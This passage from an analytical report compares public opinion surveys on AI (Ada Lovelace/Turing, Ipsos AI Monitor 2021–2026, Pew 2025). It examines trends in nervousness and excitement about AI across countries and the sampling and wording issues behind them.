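For each use of AI, the researchers subtracted each person's level of concern from the level of benefit they saw, then averaged the differences to get a net score. A score above zero means that perceived benefit outweighs concern on average.

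| Use of AI | Late 2022 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | 88% beneficial; net score 1.58 | 86% beneficial; net score 1.34 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 86% beneficial; net score 1.23 | 91% beneficial; net score 1.17 |
| Assessing loan repayment risk | Benefit ahead | Benefit ahead by less |
| Robotic care assistants | Benefit ahead | Concern just ahead; net score −0.07 |
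| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 44% concerned; evenly balanced | 59% concerned; concern ahead |
| Driverless cars | 72% concerned; concern ahead | 75% concerned; concern further ahead |

Concern rose for all six uses, none of which is a chatbot, while perceptions of benefit stayed about the same, apart from a small increase for facial recognition. The biggest reported rise, 15 points, was for welfare decisions. Only 19% of people had heard of this use in 2022 and 18% in 2024, so direct experience can't explain much of the rise. A plausible explanation is that people had become warier of AI in general and applied that wariness to whatever use the researchers described.

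Respondents viewed language models fairly positively. In 2024, 63% found them beneficial and 47% found them concerning, for a net score of 0.38. So if ChatGPT made people more worried about AI, much of that worry was about other uses of the technology.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute call their comparisons indicative, "not conclusive evidence of changes over time". They used a different company's panel for the second wave and reworded the definition of AI. The new panel could have been more negative about AI, but then its members would probably have rated the benefits lower too. Benefit ratings stayed stable, which makes the rise in concern easier to believe.

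The 2024 survey also asked about online harms that may have been AI-generated. Two thirds of respondents had encountered at least one kind a few times, and 39% had encountered one many times. False information was the most common, at 61%, followed by financial fraud and deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos), both at 58%. For each harm, at least a fifth of respondents weren't sure whether AI had been involved, so these figures are better evidence of how common the harms are online than of how much harm AI has done.

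The researchers asked in both waves what would make people more comfortable with AI. The share choosing laws and regulation rose from 62% to 72%, and the share choosing a procedure for appealing against AI decisions rose from 59% to 65%. Respondents could tick as many answers as they liked, however, and those in the second wave seem to have ticked more answers overall. For cancer scans, the share naming less human error as a benefit rose from 53% to 64%, and the share worried about over-reliance on the technology rose from 56% to 64%. For welfare decisions, the share naming speed as a benefit rose from 43% to 52%. Demand for regulation probably did grow, but because the shares naming these benefits and worries rose by similar amounts, the true increase may be well under 10 points.

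## The Ipsos AI Monitor in rich and emerging economies

Ipsos first asked its AI questions a year before ChatGPT's release, surveying 19,504 adults under 75 in 28 countries between 19 November and 3 December 2021. Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development* (2022) reports that 39% on average agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous. When Ipsos asked again in mid-2023, 52% agreed. It has repeated the survey every spring since, most recently in March and April 2026 with 23,532 adults in 32 countries.

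In most countries Ipsos questions about 500 or 1,000 members of online panels. In India it questioned about 2,200 people in 2023 and again in 2024, about 1,800 of them face to face. Its headline average gives every country the same weight, so Ireland counts for as much as Indonesia. The average can therefore change simply because the list of countries does. China, where only 34% were nervous in 2024, took part that year but not in 2023 or 2025. To avoid this problem, Ipsos compared the first two waves using only the 24 countries in both. (India was also in both, but Ipsos seems to have left it out, presumably because its 2021 interviews there were all online.)

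| Fieldwork | Countries | Nervous, all countries | Nervous, same 24 countries | Excited, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 28 | 39% | 39% | not asked |
| May–June 2023 | 31 | 52% | 51% | 54% |
| April–May 2024 | 32 | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| March–April 2025 | 30 | 53% | 52% | 52% |
| March–April 2026 | 32 | 50% | 50% | 51% |

The 24-country figures are simple averages of the national results. Ipsos added the statement that AI products "make me excited" only in 2023, so it has no data on how excited people were before ChatGPT.

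### A jump, then a plateau

Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023) reports that nervousness about AI rose by 12 points across the 24 countries, the largest change in any of its AI measures. Ipsos (2024) shows that it rose in every one of them, from 26% to 50% in Italy and from 32% to 52% in France, but by only a point in South Africa. The average has since moved by no more than about 2 points from one wave to the next. It fell in the 2026 wave, cancelling out the previous year's small increase, although Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes nervousness as growing.

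Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) attributes the shift in attitudes between the first two waves to ChatGPT, whose introduction it calls an "earthquake", and finds that attitudes haven't shifted much since. The data support the finding of little change since then, but ChatGPT's effect is harder to establish because the first two waves were nearly 18 months apart and ChatGPT appeared about a year into the gap. Image generators such as DALL-E 2 had already made news in 2022, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction on the fifth day of the second wave's fieldwork.

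Events unconnected with AI, such as the war in Ukraine and high inflation, are a weaker explanation. They might have made people gloomier about everything during the same 18 months, but the share who said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 49% to 52% in the same 24 countries. General gloom, or a panel that had become more hostile to technology, should have lowered that figure.

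People also did not report much more contact with AI. In both waves, 49% said that AI products had profoundly changed their daily lives over the past few years, and the share who knew which products used AI rose only from 50% to 51%. If ChatGPT set off the rise, it probably did so mostly through what people read and heard about AI.

Some countries don't fit the pattern of a single jump. In Japan, nervousness rose from 20% in 2021 to 23%, 25%, 29% and then 31%. In Türkiye, it rose from 48% to 58% by 2025, then fell back to 48% in 2026. Changes in a single country call for some caution, because the Turkish sample of about 500 people gives each figure a margin of error of 5 points either way, and a change between two figures a margin of about 7. Japan's sample is twice as large, and its figures have risen in every wave.

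### Excitement separates rich and emerging economies

By 2026 the regions differed a lot in excitement and, apart from North America, hardly at all in nervousness.

| Region, 2026 | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

People in Asia-Pacific were 25 points more likely than Europeans to be excited by AI products, and slightly more likely to be nervous. Regions are only a rough guide to income, since Asia-Pacific includes Japan and Australia as well as Indonesia and India. The national figures in Ipsos (2025) allow a more direct comparison. In the next table, the emerging economies are Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye. Hungary and Poland are borderline and count as rich, but moving them to the emerging group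 would change each group's average nervousness by no more than a point.

| Average of national figures, 2025 | Nervous | Excited | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 emerging economies | 53% | 64% | 67% |
| 18 rich economies | 52% | 44% | 49% |
| – of which five English-speaking | 64% | 37% | 44% |
| – of which the other 13 | 48% | 46% | 50% |

Excitement about AI is 20 points higher in the emerging economies than in the rich ones, and positive opinion of its benefits is 18 points higher, but nervousness is within a point. The pattern was similar in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Nervousness then averaged about 40% in the emerging economies that Ipsos surveyed and 38% in the rich ones, while positive opinion of AI's benefits ranged from 78% in China to 31% in France.

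People in some poorer countries are both excited and nervous about AI, and some of the least nervous countries are rich. In India, 79% were excited and 63% nervous in 2026. Those shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% of Indian respondents must have agreed with both statements. Thailand was similar in 2025, at 79% excited and 58% nervous. Among richer countries, South Koreans were 69% excited and 40% nervous in 2025. Both shares were below half in Germany (45% and 46%) and Poland (49% and 40%), and Japan has had the lowest nervousness in every wave.

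People in some cultures may agree more readily with pollsters' statements. If this were true of respondents in emerging economies, the survey would overstate both their excitement and their nervousness, and their real nervousness could be well below that of people in rich countries. Another question in the 2025 survey provides a rough check. On average, 79% of respondents in both groups of countries agreed that products using AI should have to disclose it. A strong habit of agreeing should have raised the figure for emerging economies. This result makes the problem less worrying but doesn't rule it out, because people in emerging economies might care less about disclosure.

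It is harder to explain why people in English-speaking countries are so nervous than to explain the patterns related to income. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, Britain and the United States, 61% to 67% were nervous in 2025, and of the other 25 countries only India was in that range. English-language coverage of ChatGPT can't be the whole reason, because the four of these countries surveyed in 2021 were already at 49% to 52%, when the other 20 trend countries averaged 37%. "Nervous" may be a milder word than its translations, and so easier to agree with, but English is also widely used in South Africa and Singapore, where lower shares (47% and 58%) were nervous.

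### British nerves and British hopes

British attitudes to AI are typical of the English-speaking group. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that 62% of Britons were nervous about AI products, compared with 50% across all 32 countries, and that 29% were excited, compared with 51%.

| Great Britain | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 50% | 65% | 64% | 61% | 62% |
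| Excited | not asked | 42% | 38% | 37% | 29% |
| More benefits than drawbacks | 38% | 46% | 46% | 43% | 38% |

Each British survey had about 1,000 respondents, so the change between any two has a margin of error of about 5 points. The 15-point rise in nervousness by 2023 far exceeds that margin, but the small changes since then do not.

British opinion of AI has nonetheless become less favourable since 2023, though the nervousness item doesn't show it. The share of Britons who see more benefits than drawbacks rose by 8 points between 2021 and 2023, as nervousness also rose, but was back to its 2021 level by 2026. Excitement fell by 13 points between 2023 and 2026, while nervousness stayed level. The timing roughly fits the ONS finding that the share of people who see AI as more risky than beneficial rose between 2024 and 2026.

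Ipsos suggests that AI may not be living up to the hype. Its other British results are consistent with that but don't prove it. In 2026 only 35% of Britons felt that AI had profoundly changed their daily lives, compared with 54% of people across the 32 countries. Yet 45% of British workers said AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year. Even so, 56% thought AI would make the country's job market worse, while 14% thought it would improve it.

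### Why emerging economies are keener

Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) notes that the countries most excited about AI tend to be those that most expect it to help them prosper. Across the 32 countries in the 2024 data, the correlation between excitement and the share expecting AI to improve the national economy was very strong, at 0.86 (0 means no relationship, 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and −1 means one falls perfectly as the other rises). For nervousness, the correlation was only −0.27, and it drops to about −0.1 without China.

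British opinion over time fits the same pattern. The share of Britons expecting AI to improve the economy fell 13 points, from 31% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. Excitement also fell 13 points, while nervousness stayed about the same.

This doesn't show that economic hopes cause excitement. Someone who likes AI will probably expect it to help the economy too, so the two questions partly measure the same enthusiasm. And people in fast-growing countries may be hopeful about most new technologies.

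Ipsos's other main suggestion is that low trust in government could explain some of the nervousness about AI in the United States, where 31% of people in 2025 trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. But trust does not explain nervousness in general, since the correlation between the two across the 30 countries surveyed was close to zero (0.04). Japanese trust was almost as low as American trust, at 32%, yet Japan was the least nervous country. Singapore had the highest trust, at 81%, and 58% of people there were nervous. Trust does go with excitement (0.71), especially in Southeast Asia, which Stanford HAI describes as consistently both the most optimistic region and the most trusting of its governments on AI.

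Ipsos also thinks that attitudes people held before AI shape how they see it. One version of this idea is that people who are comfortable have something to lose from upheaval, while people who aren't may welcome it. That would explain why Indonesians are more excited than Belgians. But by the same reasoning, people in rich countries should be more nervous than people in emerging ones, and on average they aren't. Nor does it explain why Germans, who are hardly worse off than the British, are so much less nervous.

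The account doesn't fit the differences within countries either. People with higher incomes have more to lose, but they are less nervous about AI than poorer people in the same country. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found a small gap in 2021, when 38% of high earners were nervous, compared with 41% of everyone else. Business owners were an exception, with 48% nervous, but 63% of them also thought that AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 52% on average. They may have thought about AI more and found reasons for both nervousness and optimism.

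Another possible explanation is that Ipsos reaches a different kind of person in emerging economies. It warns that its samples in most of these countries are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population, and represent its more "connected" part. Connected people like AI more. In the first wave, 59% of highly educated respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% of those with little education. Even if Ipsos had interviewed only highly educated people in a country where everyone else had little education, the bias would be at most 14 points, less than the 18-point gap between emerging and rich economies. The real bias should be smaller, unless people missing from online panels are less positive about AI than the less educated people on them.

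Argentina is the only one of the 12 emerging economies where Ipsos considers its sample representative of adults under 75. It was also the least excited of the 12 in 2025, at 43%, below Germany and Japan. One country can't show that unrepresentative samples explain the greater excitement elsewhere, and Argentina may be unusual for other reasons. Still, Ipsos's figures probably overstate enthusiasm among the whole population in countries like India and Indonesia. The figures for nervousness are less affected, because nervousness barely varied with education in 2021 (40% among the highly educated and 41% among the least educated).

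### Pew's 25 countries

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports much less enthusiasm for AI than Ipsos does. Pew surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025 and found more people concerned than excited about AI's growing use. No more than three in ten people were mainly excited in any country. Ipsos, surveying at about the same time, found majorities excited in 13 of its 30 countries, with a high of 80% in Indonesia.

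The difference in question format probably explains most of this gap. Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern, while Ipsos let them agree with separate statements about each. An Indian respondent who is both excited and nervous counts towards Ipsos's excited total but not towards Pew's "mainly excited" group. The Pew results are therefore compatible with Ipsos's finding that excitement and nervousness often go together, but they show that Ipsos's high excitement figures don't mean people in emerging economies have few worries.

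Only 14% of Indians told Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI, while 67% of Indian respondents to the Ipsos survey claimed a good understanding of what AI is. The two questions are quite different, and people can claim to understand something they have heard little about, but a gap of more than 50 points suggests that Ipsos surveyed an unusually well-connected part of the Indian public.

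### Nervous about products, or about catastrophe?

The nervousness item refers to "products and services", which suggests phone apps and customer-service chatbots more than human extinction. People might agree with it because they worry about their personal data, their jobs or fake videos, or because they dislike dealing with machines.

Ipsos came closer to asking about catastrophe in a separate survey of predictions for 2023. On average across 34 countries, 27% of people thought it likely that a rogue AI program would cause problems around the world that year (World Economic Forum, 2023). That is about half the share who said in mid-2023 that AI products made them nervous, and the "problems" in the survey question need not mean a disaster.

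Countries also rank differently on expectation of a rogue AI and on nervousness. The World Economic Forum names China among the countries where expectation of a rogue AI was much higher than average. Yet China has been among the least nervous countries, at 30% in 2021 and 34% in 2024, and it was the most excited in 2024.
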